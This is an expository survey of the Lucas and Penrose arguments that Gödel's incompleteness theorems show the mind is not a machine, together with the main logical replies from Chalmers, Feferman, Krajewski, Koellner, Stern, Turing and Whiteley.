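In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the Stanford logician Feferman states both theorems exactly. Let F be any formal system that contains PA, and let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a proof in F of 0=1.

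- **First incompleteness theorem.** If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F). If F is ω-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.
- **Second incompleteness theorem.** PA proves that Con(F) and G(F) are equivalent. So if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F).

A system is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks that property. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose need only the fact that a consistent F does not prove G(F), so they don't require ω-consistency.

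The second theorem holds because the reasoning from "F is consistent" to G(F) uses only facts about numbers and codes. This reasoning can be formalized in PA and also in F, so F can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F). If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do.

Gödel's original paper dealt with one particular formal system and related ones. *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) quotes a 1963 note in which Gödel credited Turing with the definition of a formal system that made the theorems completely general. Any program that prints sentences of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so the theorems apply to computers as well as to axioms on paper.

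### Lucas's argument

Lucas's paper of 1961 turns this into an argument about minds. Krajewski reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system S. It has a fixed stock of operations and starting assumptions, which we can write down as rules and axioms, and each run of the machine then corresponds to a proof.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic. The sentences it produces as true are the theorems of S.
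3. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(S). If S is inconsistent, the machine will produce any sentence at all, so it is no model of a mind.
4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(S) is true. A mind can therefore do something that this machine cannot.

The steps apply to any machine, so Lucas concludes that no machine is a complete model of the mind. He compares the argument to a game. The mechanist, his name for someone who thinks the mind is a machine, first has to specify a definite machine. Lucas then points to something the machine cannot do.

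The mechanist might add G(S) to the machine as a new axiom, but that produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that generates one Gödel sentence after another doesn't help either, because the machine with that rule still corresponds to a formal system. Turing had observed that outdoing one machine is not the same as outdoing all of them at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't need to outdo them all at once, since the question is whether any single machine is the same as a mind. This is a good answer, provided that he can outdo each machine he is given.

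### Penrose's first argument

Turing's theorem about halting is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to machines. Lucas later explained that he used Gödel's because it raises questions of truth, which he thought bear on the nature of mind. Penrose used Turing's in *Shadows of the Mind*. He had learned of Gödel's theorem in logic lectures at Cambridge in 1952–53. He recalls that his view at the time was probably close to what people now call strong AI, and the lectures changed his mind.

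His version uses a numbered list of programs, where $C_q(n)$ is program q running on input n. Suppose A is a procedure for discovering that computations run for ever. Given q and n, A halts only if $C_q(n)$ never halts, though A may fail to halt even when $C_q(n)$ runs for ever.

When A is given the same number twice, the computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so it appears somewhere on the list, say as program k. Then A(k, k) and $C_k(k)$ are the same computation. If it halted, A would be wrongly reporting that $C_k(k)$ never halts. So it never halts, and A never reports this. But someone who knows that A makes no mistakes can follow these steps and conclude that $C_k(k)$ runs for ever.

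Suppose A contained every method mathematicians have for establishing such facts, and they could know that A was sound. They could then establish a fact that A misses, which is a contradiction. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to establish mathematical truths. Chalmers agrees, and Penrose observed in 1996 that none of his nine commentators had disputed this conclusion.

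The word "knowably" makes the conclusion much weaker than the claim that mathematicians use no algorithm. Mathematicians might use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose recognises this, and he spends much of *Shadows of the Mind* trying to show that it is not a believable account of mathematics. He also argues about methods that the whole mathematical community shares, whereas Lucas argues about any one person who can follow Gödel's proof.

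### The human advantage depends on knowing that F is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this too. Chalmers asks what we should expect if some sound system F captured all our reasoning. We could prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but we could prove neither that F is consistent nor that G(F) is true. This situation isn't paradoxical, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that we are in it.

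| Who is reasoning | "If F is consistent, then G(F)" | G(F) on its own |
|---|---|---|
| F, if it is consistent | Proves it | Does not prove it |
| F with Con(F) as an extra axiom | Proves it | Proves it |
| A person who has followed Gödel's proof | Proves it | Can conclude it on learning that F is consistent |

Aaronson points out that when Penrose claims people can see that G(F) is true, he is really claiming they can see that F is consistent. A computer that is allowed to assume F is consistent can also prove G(F).

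The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection before Lucas published his argument. In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) recalls presenting it to Putnam in Princeton, and Putnam replying that nobody can know the Gödel sentence is true without knowing that the system is consistent.

Lucas must be able to judge the consistency of any machine the mechanist offers, not just of PA, which few people doubt is consistent. Judging consistency in general is as hard as the halting problem. We can add to PA an axiom saying that a certain Turing machine never halts. If the machine does halt, PA can prove this by tracing the run step by step, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. If the machine never halts, the new axiom is true and the system is consistent (given that PA is sound). Anyone who could always tell which of these systems are consistent could therefore compute the halting function.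 People with that ability would already outdo every Turing machine, and the argument would not need Gödel's theorem. Experts have also misjudged particular systems. The logician Gottlob Frege built one as a foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

Lucas has two replies. One is that people do prove systems consistent, since Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof from inside the system. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved PA consistent using transfinite induction, a principle that goes beyond PA.

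This is true, but a machine can use Gentzen's principle too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that the wider principles must themselves be consistent, and that although we can step outside PA, it isn't clear that we can step outside ourselves. According to Feferman, logicians in practice show that one system is consistent if another is, and they make progress when they have better reasons to trust the second system. This builds well-founded confidence in one system at a time, but it doesn't show that they can judge every system a mechanist might propose.

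Lucas's other reply is that the mechanist should supply the missing knowledge by saying whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if the machine can't prove the sentence, it must be consistent and the sentence is true.

Both inferences are valid. But F proves G(F) exactly when F is inconsistent, so a mechanist who doesn't know whether F is consistent cannot answer Lucas's question of whether F proves G(F). Krajewski adds that a machine could also ask this question and draw the right conclusion from each answer. Lucas would say that a mechanist who cannot vouch for a model's consistency hasn't offered a serious model. That might be a fair rule for a debate, but Lucas claims that mechanism is *false*, and a mechanist might be unable to vouch for the consistency of a machine that is in fact the right model.

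Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, and that an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. He acknowledged that a machine could have an inconsistency that nobody ever finds. But mechanists don't need Putnam's suggestion, because Chalmers finds that the Gödelian argument fails even if we are sound.

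### Being a machine without knowing which

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that Lucas has to understand a system before he can do anything with its Gödel sentence. We understand some systems well enough for this, but our own, if we have one, could be far too complicated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this criticism, the most that follows is that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or any system that does is beyond human comprehension.

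Lucas answers that if he is a machine, he is some definite machine, and it must in principle be possible to know which. When Lucas first presented the paper, the philosopher Michael Dummett told him that every mathematician in the world could help him work this out. Lucas adds that computers could translate the machine's code into something more readable.

This help would make it easier to write down the Gödel sentence, which is a mechanical task once one has the program, but it would not establish that the program is consistent. A mind could also be a definite machine without being able to find out which one it is.

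Krajewski imagines a civilisation of robots that evolves on the Moon until it produces Luke, a robot with exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Luke can prove that if Lucas is consistent, then the Gödel sentence for Lucas is true. Lucas can prove the same about Luke. Neither can establish that the other is consistent, and Luke might be just as sure as Lucas of his own superiority.

Neuroscientists might be able to examine a brain and find out which system, F, it runs. Chalmers replies that they would be using evidence from outside F. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove from its own axioms and rules. It doesn't prevent someone whose reasoning F captures from learning things about F through observation, even that F is consistent.

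### Could we inspect our own axioms?

Penrose needs to show that if an algorithm captured mathematicians' reasoning, they could see that it was sound. In *The Emperor's New Mind* he rejects the idea that the algorithm could be too obscure for us to judge, because this "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about". In his view, mathematicians don't follow rules they cannot understand, but accept a step when they can reduce it to something simple and obvious.

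Section 3.3 of *Shadows of the Mind* develops this into an argument by treating the system F as a set of axioms and rules of inference. If F captures mathematicians' reasoning, they can see that each axiom is true. They can also see that each rule is valid, since it is hard to believe that mathematics depends on rules that mathematicians would find "fundamentally dubious". Valid rules applied to true axioms produce only truths. So mathematicians would know that F is sound, and the Gödelian argument would show that F does not capture their reasoning after all.

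Chalmers considers this one of the least convincing sections in the book, although Penrose's first argument depends on it. The program might simulate an entire brain. It would take in a sentence, run for a long time, and output "yes" or "no". We have no reason to expect that we could divide such a program into axioms and rules and check them one by one.

A method due to William Craig turns any such program into an equivalent set of axioms. The nth sentence the program accepts becomes an axiom that repeats it n times. If the third accepted sentence is "7 is prime", for example, the corresponding axiom is "7 is prime and 7 is prime and 7 is prime". One can test whether a formula is an axiom by counting the repetitions, running the program until it has accepted that many sentences, and checking whether the last one matches the repeated sentence. But the axioms only restate the program's outputs,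 so to see that all of them are true, one would already have to know that the program never accepts a falsehood.

Mathematicians' high standards for written proofs don't settle the matter either. Feferman says mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and only then check them. Every step of a written proof can be obvious even if nobody understands the brain process by which mathematicians found the steps and judged them obvious.

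Putnam made a related criticism in his review of *Shadows of the Mind*. As Krajewski explains it, Penrose assumes that once we know a program, we can understand what it does. But we could have the complete code and still not know whether its output is consistent. Programmers are often in a similar position with large, ordinary software.

Penrose replied in 1996 that section 3.3 was meant to show that such an algorithm is implausible, and that he had never called it impossible. The algorithm would have to settle questions that ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle, yet our remote ancestors gained nothing from being able to answer such questions. He finds it more believable that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding.

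Evolution plausibly favoured a general ability to reason. Such an ability could have helped our ancestors, and later turned out to work for set theory, whether or not it was computable. The evolutionary point therefore does not support the claim that understanding is uncomputable.

Penrose also doubted that people could build such an algorithm deliberately. This doubt has been harder to maintain since October 2026, when Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm of the company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The model acquired its mathematical ability through training, not from axioms and rules that someone wrote into it, and nobody can certify by inspection that everything it asserts is true. This shows that powerful mathematical ability can arise in a program that nobody can fully inspect, although it doesn't show that a program could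 match all of human mathematics.

Penrose also replies that we can know the procedures that produced the program, such as training a neural network, even if the finished program is unfathomable. From these procedures, he argues, we could construct the formal system that the program represents. If we could, we would have a way of listing the program's theorems, but knowing how a system came about doesn't tell us that it is consistent, so Putnam's objection still applies.

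### Feferman's corrections

Feferman also found a series of technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. He is himself convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that conviction.

One of the errors is Penrose's statement that if F is consistent, it remains consistent when its Gödel sentence, G(F), is added. Feferman gives a counterexample. Let F be PA with one extra axiom, "PA is inconsistent". This axiom is presumably false, but F is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. G(F) is equivalent to the consistency of F, and F contains PA, so F together with G(F) proves that PA is consistent, which contradicts the extra axiom. A mechanist who answered Lucas by adding the Gödel sentence would have turned a consistent machine into an inconsistent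 one. Adding G(F) is certain to preserve consistency if F is sound, but not if F is merely consistent.

Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings. Most of the errors involved ω-consistency, which he agreed was "essentially a red herring". Feferman did not think the errors were enough to defeat the argument.

Feferman's deeper complaint is that Penrose connects knowing that a system is sound with *Platonism*, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. Few philosophers of mathematics accept the strong form of this view that Gödel held about sets. Penrose replies that his argument needs only sentences of the form "this computation never halts", which are definitely true or false even on the weakest form of Platonism. This reply seems right and removes one objection, but it doesn't help anyone find out which systems are sound.

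### Krajewski's general refutation

Perhaps a cleverer strategy could succeed where Gödel sentences fail. Krajewski proves that no systematic strategy can. Number all the programs that output sentences of arithmetic. A strategy R takes the number n of a program and returns a sentence R(n), as an example of something that the program doesn't prove. Krajewski asks for very little:

- R is computable.
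- R gives an answer for every consistent program, and perhaps for some others.
- If program n is consistent, R(n) is not among the sentences it proves.

Even if R(n) doesn't have to be true, R's answers must together be inconsistent. Suppose they were consistent. Since R is computable, some program k outputs exactly those answers. Program k is then consistent, so R must answer it with a sentence that k doesn't output. But k outputs all of R's answers, which is a contradiction.

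No program can list exactly the consistent programs, so any computable strategy that affirms the Gödel sentence of every consistent program will also affirm the Gödel sentences of some inconsistent ones. An inconsistent program proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false, so someone who affirms the Gödel sentence of every program affirms many falsehoods.

Penrose could object that he needs to answer only *sound* systems. Krajewski proves a second version for this case, showing that R's answers must still include at least one falsehood. The two theorems show that nobody can prove that the mind is not a machine by following a fixed procedure of this kind, but they do not show that the mind is a machine.

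That leaves the possibility of a procedure that isn't computable. Lucas says he offers a style of argument, which a mind adapts to each new case. After adding infinitely many Gödel sentences, one can go on only by using *transfinite ordinals*, which continue the counting beyond all the whole numbers. No algorithm can name all the ordinals needed. Lucas is confident that people will invent new names when the standard ones run out, but Douglas Hofstadter concluded from the same fact that every human being will eventually reach a limit too.

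Nobody has shown that human ingenuity goes further here than any algorithm could. Lucas may believe that it does, but his argument was supposed to prove it. Krajewski likewise objects that if Lucas's way of answering machines is computable, the theorem applies to it, and if Lucas says it isn't, he has assumed his conclusion.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a December 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A diophantine problem is the question of whether an equation such as $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$ has whole-number solutions. It is absolutely unsolvable if no proof a human mind could conceive would settle it.

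Gödel assumed that human mathematics is consistent. Suppose a machine can list every sentence of arithmetic that people could ever prove. Its system is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true, but people cannot prove it. That sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions, so people can never settle whether the equation has any. If no machine can produce that list, the mind surpasses every machine, though there might still be problems it cannot solve.

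Lucas counts Gödel as an ally because Gödel thought that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, from which it follows that the mind is not a machine. Gödel did believe this, but as Krajewski explains, he held the belief independently of his theorem and did not think the theorem was enough to prove it. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that what had been proved so far did not rule out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition. People might even discover such a machine empirically, but they could never prove that it was equivalent, or that it produced only correct theorems.

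Later work supports Gödel's caution. Krajewski reports that when Peter Koellner added a symbol for "it is known that" to formal arithmetic, he could prove the disjunction, but exact counterparts of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments failed. Even the disjunction depends on an idealisation. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought it far from obvious what it means to say that the human mind, or even one person's mind, is a Turing machine.

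The disjunction supports the claim that minds surpass machines only if people can in principle solve every diophantine problem, and neither Lucas nor Penrose has shown that they can. Penrose writes that, before he attended the Cambridge lectures, the thought that some mathematical truths might be inaccessible to human reason had disturbed him, and that he was "enormously gratified" to hear that Gödel's theorem asserted no such thing. But the theorem doesn't rule out such truths. Penrose conceded in 1996 that, when the matter is put in terms of unsolvable equations, it does not seem out of the question that a machine equivalent to human mathematical understanding exists, but he thought another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* went well beyond this one.

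## Whether we can know that our own reasoning is sound

### Penrose's second argument

The argument that Penrose thought went further comes near the end of chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind*, where he summarises it in a dialogue with an imaginary robot mathematician. He later called it the central new argument of the book, and was puzzled that Chalmers was the only one of his nine commentators to discuss it in detail. Chalmers restates it in seven steps, using "I am F" as short for "the formal system F captures my powers of reasoning".

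1. Suppose that I am F, and consider what I can know on that supposition.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. A sound system stays sound when we add a true statement to it, so I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
3. So I know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I am now equivalent to F′, because I am F and I know that I am F.
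6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning after all.
7. The same steps work for any formal system, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Penrose's first argument failed because it required us to see that F is sound by examining it. Suppose a robot's maker gives it a printout of its program, millions of pages long. The first argument works only if the robot can read the printout and verify that the program is sound. The second requires only that the robot believe its own reasoning is sound. The robot can then infer that if the printout describes how it reasons, the program in the printout is sound too.

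The second argument also deals with the objection that we might learn from outside evidence, such as a brain scan, that we are F, because F′ already contains that information.

Chalmers could find no quick refutation, but he pointed out that the argument shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F, because step 2 relies on that knowledge. This would still be awkward for artificial intelligence, since it would mean we could never discover by experiment which system we are.

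Penrose replied that merely supposing I am F is enough. I can reason that if I am F, then F′ is sound and G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can also derive this conditional. But F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can derive G(F′), which Gödel's theorem forbids. So I am not F, even if I never had any evidence about whether I was.

### A contradiction without a computer

A robot that ran F could recite the same seven steps and conclude that it did not run F, so at least one of its premises would have to be wrong. Chalmers came to think the wrong one is "I know that I am sound". He credits the central idea of his reply to Daryl McCullough, who gives his own version in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995).

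The reply concerns any reasoner that can do arithmetic and make statements about its own beliefs, whether it is a person, a computer or something else. Write ⊢ A if the reasoner can assert A with complete certainty, and B(A) for "I believe A". Chalmers makes four assumptions:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ B(A). Whatever the reasoner can assert, it can also assert that it believes.
2. ⊢ (B(A) and B(A → C)) → B(C). It knows that it draws the conclusions that follow from its beliefs.
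3. ⊢ B(A) → B(B(A)). It knows, in effect, that assumption 1 is true of it.
4. ⊢ not B(false). It asserts that it does not believe a contradiction, or in other words that it is consistent.

If we repeat Gödel's construction of G(F) with "I do not believe" in place of "no number codes a proof in F of", we get a sentence N that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". N uses the symbol B instead of a formula about proofs in F, so the construction works whether or not a machine could list the reasoner's beliefs.

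The reasoner can assert every line of the following derivation.

| Line | Statement | In words | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N ↔ not B(N) | N is true exactly when I don't believe N | How N was built |
| 6 | B(N) → B(not B(N)) | If I believe N, I believe that I don't believe it | 1, 2, 5 |
| 7 | B(N) → B(B(N)) | If I believe N, I also believe that I do believe it | 3 |
| 8 | B(N) → B(false) | So if I believe N, I believe a contradiction | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
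| 9 | B(false) → B(N) | A contradiction implies everything, so if I believe one, I believe N | 1, 2 |
| 10 | N ↔ not B(false) | So N is true exactly when I am consistent | 5, 8, 9 |
| 11 | B(N) | I assert that I am consistent, so I assert N, so I believe N | 1, 4, 10 |
| 12 | B(false) | So I believe a contradiction | 8, 11 |

Line 12 contradicts assumption 4. (In Chalmers's online text, the last line cites itself and line 9, but it should cite lines 8 and 11. The derivation is valid with that correction.) If B(A) means "F proves A", these lines are a proof of Gödel's second theorem. Chalmers argues that they work just as well when B means belief.

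One of the four assumptions must be given up. Real people certainly violate the first three, because they overlook consequences and lose track of what they believe. But Penrose's argument is about an idealised mathematician who does neither, and Chalmers thinks Penrose relies on all four assumptions without stating them. That makes assumption 4 the natural one to drop. It is also weaker than the soundness assumption Penrose needs. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but we cannot know it with complete certainty. Krajewski uses the name "Gödel's Unknowability Thesis" for the closely related claim that we cannot prove our own consistency.

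Penrose blamed the contradiction in his seven steps on the supposition "I am F". Chalmers derives a similar contradiction without supposing this, so the contradiction is no evidence against the supposition.

### Minds that are not computers

McCullough makes the same point without symbols by describing an experiment. Probes in a subject's brain read the subject's beliefs. A light marked "yes" flashes when the subject believes the answer to a question is yes, and a light marked "no" flashes when the subject believes it is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?"

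If the subject believes the answer is no, the "no" light flashes and the belief is false. A subject whose beliefs are all true will therefore never make the "no" light flash, so the correct answer is no. Anyone watching can say so, but the subject can't believe it without being wrong. A subject who reasons "my beliefs are sound, so the light won't flash" makes the light flash by believing that conclusion. Neither thinking harder nor having a brain that relied on quantum physics would help, because the problem doesn't depend on how the brain arrives at its beliefs.

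McCullough gives a precise example by adding every true statement of arithmetic to the standard axioms of set theory. The resulting theory can settle every halting question, and no machine can list its theorems. But the theory can still express that a given statement is one of its theorems, which is enough for Gödel's theorem to apply, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. By contrast, the set of all true statements of arithmetic, without the set theory, escapes Gödel's theorem because no formula of arithmetic can pick out the true statements, not merely because the set is uncomputable.

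This is a problem for Penrose's wider position. He thinks a future physics will describe the brain mathematically, even if that physics is uncomputable. McCullough argues that such a description would let us write a formula for "an idealised human brain would find this statement unassailable" and use it to construct a sentence like N for human beings. If we were also certain of our own soundness, we would contradict ourselves. So either we can't have that certainty, or no mathematics can describe the brain. The second option is close to the position Penrose labels D, which he rejects.

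Someone can take only justified steps and still be unable to vouch for a theory that includes all of their reasoning. McCullough imagines a mathematician who counts a statement as unassailable only if PA proves it or it is the Gödel sentence of a theory made up entirely of unassailable statements. The mathematician starts with PA, adds its Gödel sentence to get a stronger theory, and repeats. After a while the mathematician sees that a program could do this, merges all the theories so far into one, and continues from there. Each theory seems as safe as the one before. But if the mathematician formalised *all* of this reasoning, including the leap from a theory to its Gödel sentence, the resulting theory would prove its own Gödel sentence. No consistent theory does that, so some of the reasoning always has to stay outside the theory that the mathematician is vouching for.

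### Penrose's reply

Penrose found it hard to believe that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods. He wrote that the whole point of a proof is to produce belief, and that anyone who believes a method's results should also believe that the method is sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas had similarly suggested in 1976 that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

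We rely on the soundness of our reasoning whenever we use it, but an assumption we can't avoid can still be false. Chalmers's derivation applies only to a reasoner who is certain that everything it accepts is consistent and uses that as a premise, not to one who merely accepts individual proofs. Penrose also warned that science would collapse if mathematics were fundamentally unsound. This answers critics who say we are unsound, but Chalmers grants that we are sound.

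Penrose's main answer is to restrict the reasoner's assertions to sentences of the form "this computation never halts", which he calls P-sentences. He then describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true, which no computer could do. The reasoner may privately believe, correctly, that all its assertions are true. For such a reasoner, "I do not assert this sentence" is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it, and the contradiction disappears. Penrose compares this to set theory, where one can reason safely about sets, and sets of sets, but not about the set of all sets.

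This reply is good, though limited. It shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if we restrict what it may assert. It also restores a difference between computers and other reasoners. If the reasoner is a computer, "I never assert this sentence" is a P-sentence, because it states that a certain program never produces a certain output.

But a program could also print every P-sentence that PA proves and store an unprinted note that everything it prints is true. If PA is sound, the note is correct, and no contradiction arises as long as the program doesn't use the note to print more sentences. The note implies that PA is consistent, which is a true P-sentence that the program never prints. Penrose's imaginary reasoner omits no such sentence, since it already asserts every true P-sentence. To apply the comparison to people, Penrose would have to show that we can turn our trust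 in our own reasoning into new assertions without limit and never go wrong. No computer could do that, so assuming that people can comes very close to assuming the conclusion.

Penrose did not rely only on the second argument, and he thought critics would have to defeat each of his arguments separately. He also wrote that he would like to hear a professional logician's view of the second argument.

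### What logicians found

Several logicians discussed the argument, including Per Lindström (2001, 2006) and Stewart Shapiro (2003). In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro found that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability themselves. If so, its premises are inconsistent even without any assumption about machines.

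Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, confirmed this by formalising the argument line by line. Let K(A) mean that an idealised human mind could prove A. The argument uses two principles:

- If K(A), then A. Whatever the mind can prove is true.
- Once we have derived A, we may conclude K(A). The mind can follow our derivation.

John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these two principles, though both sound harmless, contradict each other, given a little arithmetic. The proof uses a sentence D that is true exactly when K(D) is false. If K(D) were true, D would be true by the first principle, and so K(D) would be false. Therefore K(D) is false, which makes D true. We have now derived D, so K(D) is true by the second principle, which is a contradiction.

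We can avoid the paradox by applying the two principles only to sentences of arithmetic, much as Penrose proposed in his reply, but Stern shows that Penrose's argument then breaks down in two places. First, the system F′ includes the axiom "I am F", which is about what a mind can prove and is not a sentence of arithmetic, so we can no longer infer that F′ is sound. Second, "If I am F, then G(F′)" isn't a sentence of arithmetic either, so we can no longer infer that the mind can prove it.

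Another remedy is to limit what the language can say. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, uses a system in which "it is provable that" attaches directly to a sentence instead of to its code number, so nobody can construct D or N. He deliberately grants Penrose's side a great deal. For each sentence A, the mind in this system knows that if it can prove A, then A is true. It therefore knows, one sentence at a time, that it is sound, which is roughly what Chalmers said we cannot know. Even so, the mind may still be a machine:

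| Claim | Consistent with the system? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine does this | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| The mind knows of a particular Turing machine that it does this | No | William Reinhardt |

The last two rows are easy to mix up. A mind in this system can know that it is a machine, but it can't know which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had proved that the mind is not a machine had only seen that it can't know which machine it is.

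These results deal with Lucas's argument and Penrose's first argument. Penrose's second argument also needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") makes such notions hard to handle. Gödel had hoped that solving such paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner tested the idea in DTK, a system with suitable notions of truth and provability. Penrose's second argument is invalid in DTK, and the system can neither prove nor refute the claim that minds surpass machines. Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would alter either result.

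Stern did find theories of truth in which a different argument against mechanism works. In these theories neither the liar sentence nor its negation is true, so "the liar sentence or its negation" isn't true either. But any system that uses ordinary logic proves this sentence, because it has the form "A or not A". If the mind proves only truths, it can't prove the sentence, so it differs from every such system. The difference, though, is that the machine proves something the mind doesn't. Stern finds the argument unconvincing because it depends on a peculiarity of how these theories treat the liar sentence, and not on mathematical insight.

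Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejects by interpreting the formulas involved as statements about arithmetic. Even with those steps, the argument doesn't reach Penrose's conclusion. It leaves open that one formal system captures all the arithmetic people can know, and shows only that people would then know some truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. In *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they add that a proof that the mind differs from every formal system doesn't establish which of them can prove more. If a system can prove more than we can, we will never be able to settle whether it is consistent.

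Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, defends a version of the argument that uses only Turing machines and requires the person to be sound in a much more limited respect. In the simplest version, an experimenter hands someone a program and says that it computes everything they assert. The person answers that, being sound, they can see that the program's Gödel sentence is true. Savelyev points out that they can't actually assert that sentence, because they have only the experimenter's word that the program describes them. He therefore asks what the person would assert *if* the program did describe them. His theorem is that some person, as part of a certain simple physical system, cannot be both computable and sound in the required sense. Concluding that people are not computable still requires knowing that they are sound in that sense.

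The argument fails whether or not we are consistent, so its critics don't need to agree on which we are. Some say we may be consistent machines that can't tell we are consistent, while others say we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski notes that a defender could complain about this disagreement.

Some logicians also doubt that the question makes sense in this form. Koellner's idealised mind knows every truth of pure logic, and most of those contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He granted that assumption only to give Penrose's side every advantage, and he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. Stern doubts that anyone can say anything both interesting and coherent about what a human mind could prove in principle.

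## Where the argument assumes human specialness

These arguments compare a computer with an idealized mathematician who never dies, never makes a mistake and never runs out of paper. The computer must run one fixed program, and a single false output disqualifies it. If the human does better, these unequal standards may be the reason.

People assume *human specialness* when they exempt human minds from a limit they apply to other things, without independent evidence that minds escape it. Humans may well be special, and it is legitimate to conclude that they are. But defenders of the quantum-mind argument are trying to show that minds differ from machines, so they can't assume it. They might be making this assumption in three places.

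| Exemption | The limit | What would justify excusing people |
|---|---|---|
| From formal limits | Every consistent machine leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved | Evidence that people can reach all such truths |
| From error | A machine fails if it ever gives a wrong answer | People who are never wrong under the same rules |
| From ordinary biology | Microtubules in roots and livers do no thinking | A difference in the microtubules of human neurons that bears on thought |

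### Truths that a person cannot assert

Turing (1950) discussed the appeal to Gödel's theorem as the "mathematical objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He imagined an interrogator asking a computer whether some other machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. For every computer, there is a machine about which it will either answer wrongly or never answer.

The reason is the same one that rules out a program for the halting function. The other machine can consult the computer about itself and then do the opposite of what the computer predicts. The computer can avoid error only by never replying, in which case the other machine never answers "yes", a fact that we can work out but the computer can't report.

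Turing replied that his opponents had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. But he thought the objection deserved a fuller answer. He granted that we feel superior when a machine gives a wrong answer, and that the feeling is genuine, but he didn't attach much importance to it because we often give wrong answers ourselves.

Turing may even have had some sympathy with the other side. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing said that any theorem-proving machine will sometimes fail to give an answer where "a mathematician would be able to". Copeland explains how Turing could say this and still think minds are machines. In letters from about 1940, Turing had imagined many machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. On Copeland's reading, a mathematician who finds a new method of proof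 becomes, in effect, a different and more powerful machine. Each of these machines has a Gödel sentence it can't prove, but the mathematician may be able to prove that sentence after becoming a later one.

If one fixed rule could generate the whole succession of machines, the mind is a single machine. Otherwise, a mathematician with an endless career would exceed what any single machine can do, even though they would be equivalent to some machine on any given day. Copeland declines to say which is true, and Gödel's theorem doesn't settle it.

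The philosopher C. H. Whiteley found a quicker way to show that people have limits of this kind. His test case, slightly reworded, is:

*Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.*

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself. He therefore can't consistently assert it, and since that is what the sentence states, it is true. Other people can consistently assert it, but Lucas can't, however well he understands the reasoning.

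If a machine's failure to assert its Gödel sentence made it inferior to Lucas, then Lucas's failure to assert Whiteley's sentence would make him inferior to his readers. The same problem would arise for any reader whose name replaced his in the sentence. Whiteley's example shows that someone with no less insight than others can still be unable to assert a truth that they can assert. It doesn't show that Lucas is a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley said he was not defending mechanism, and objected only to settling the issue by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

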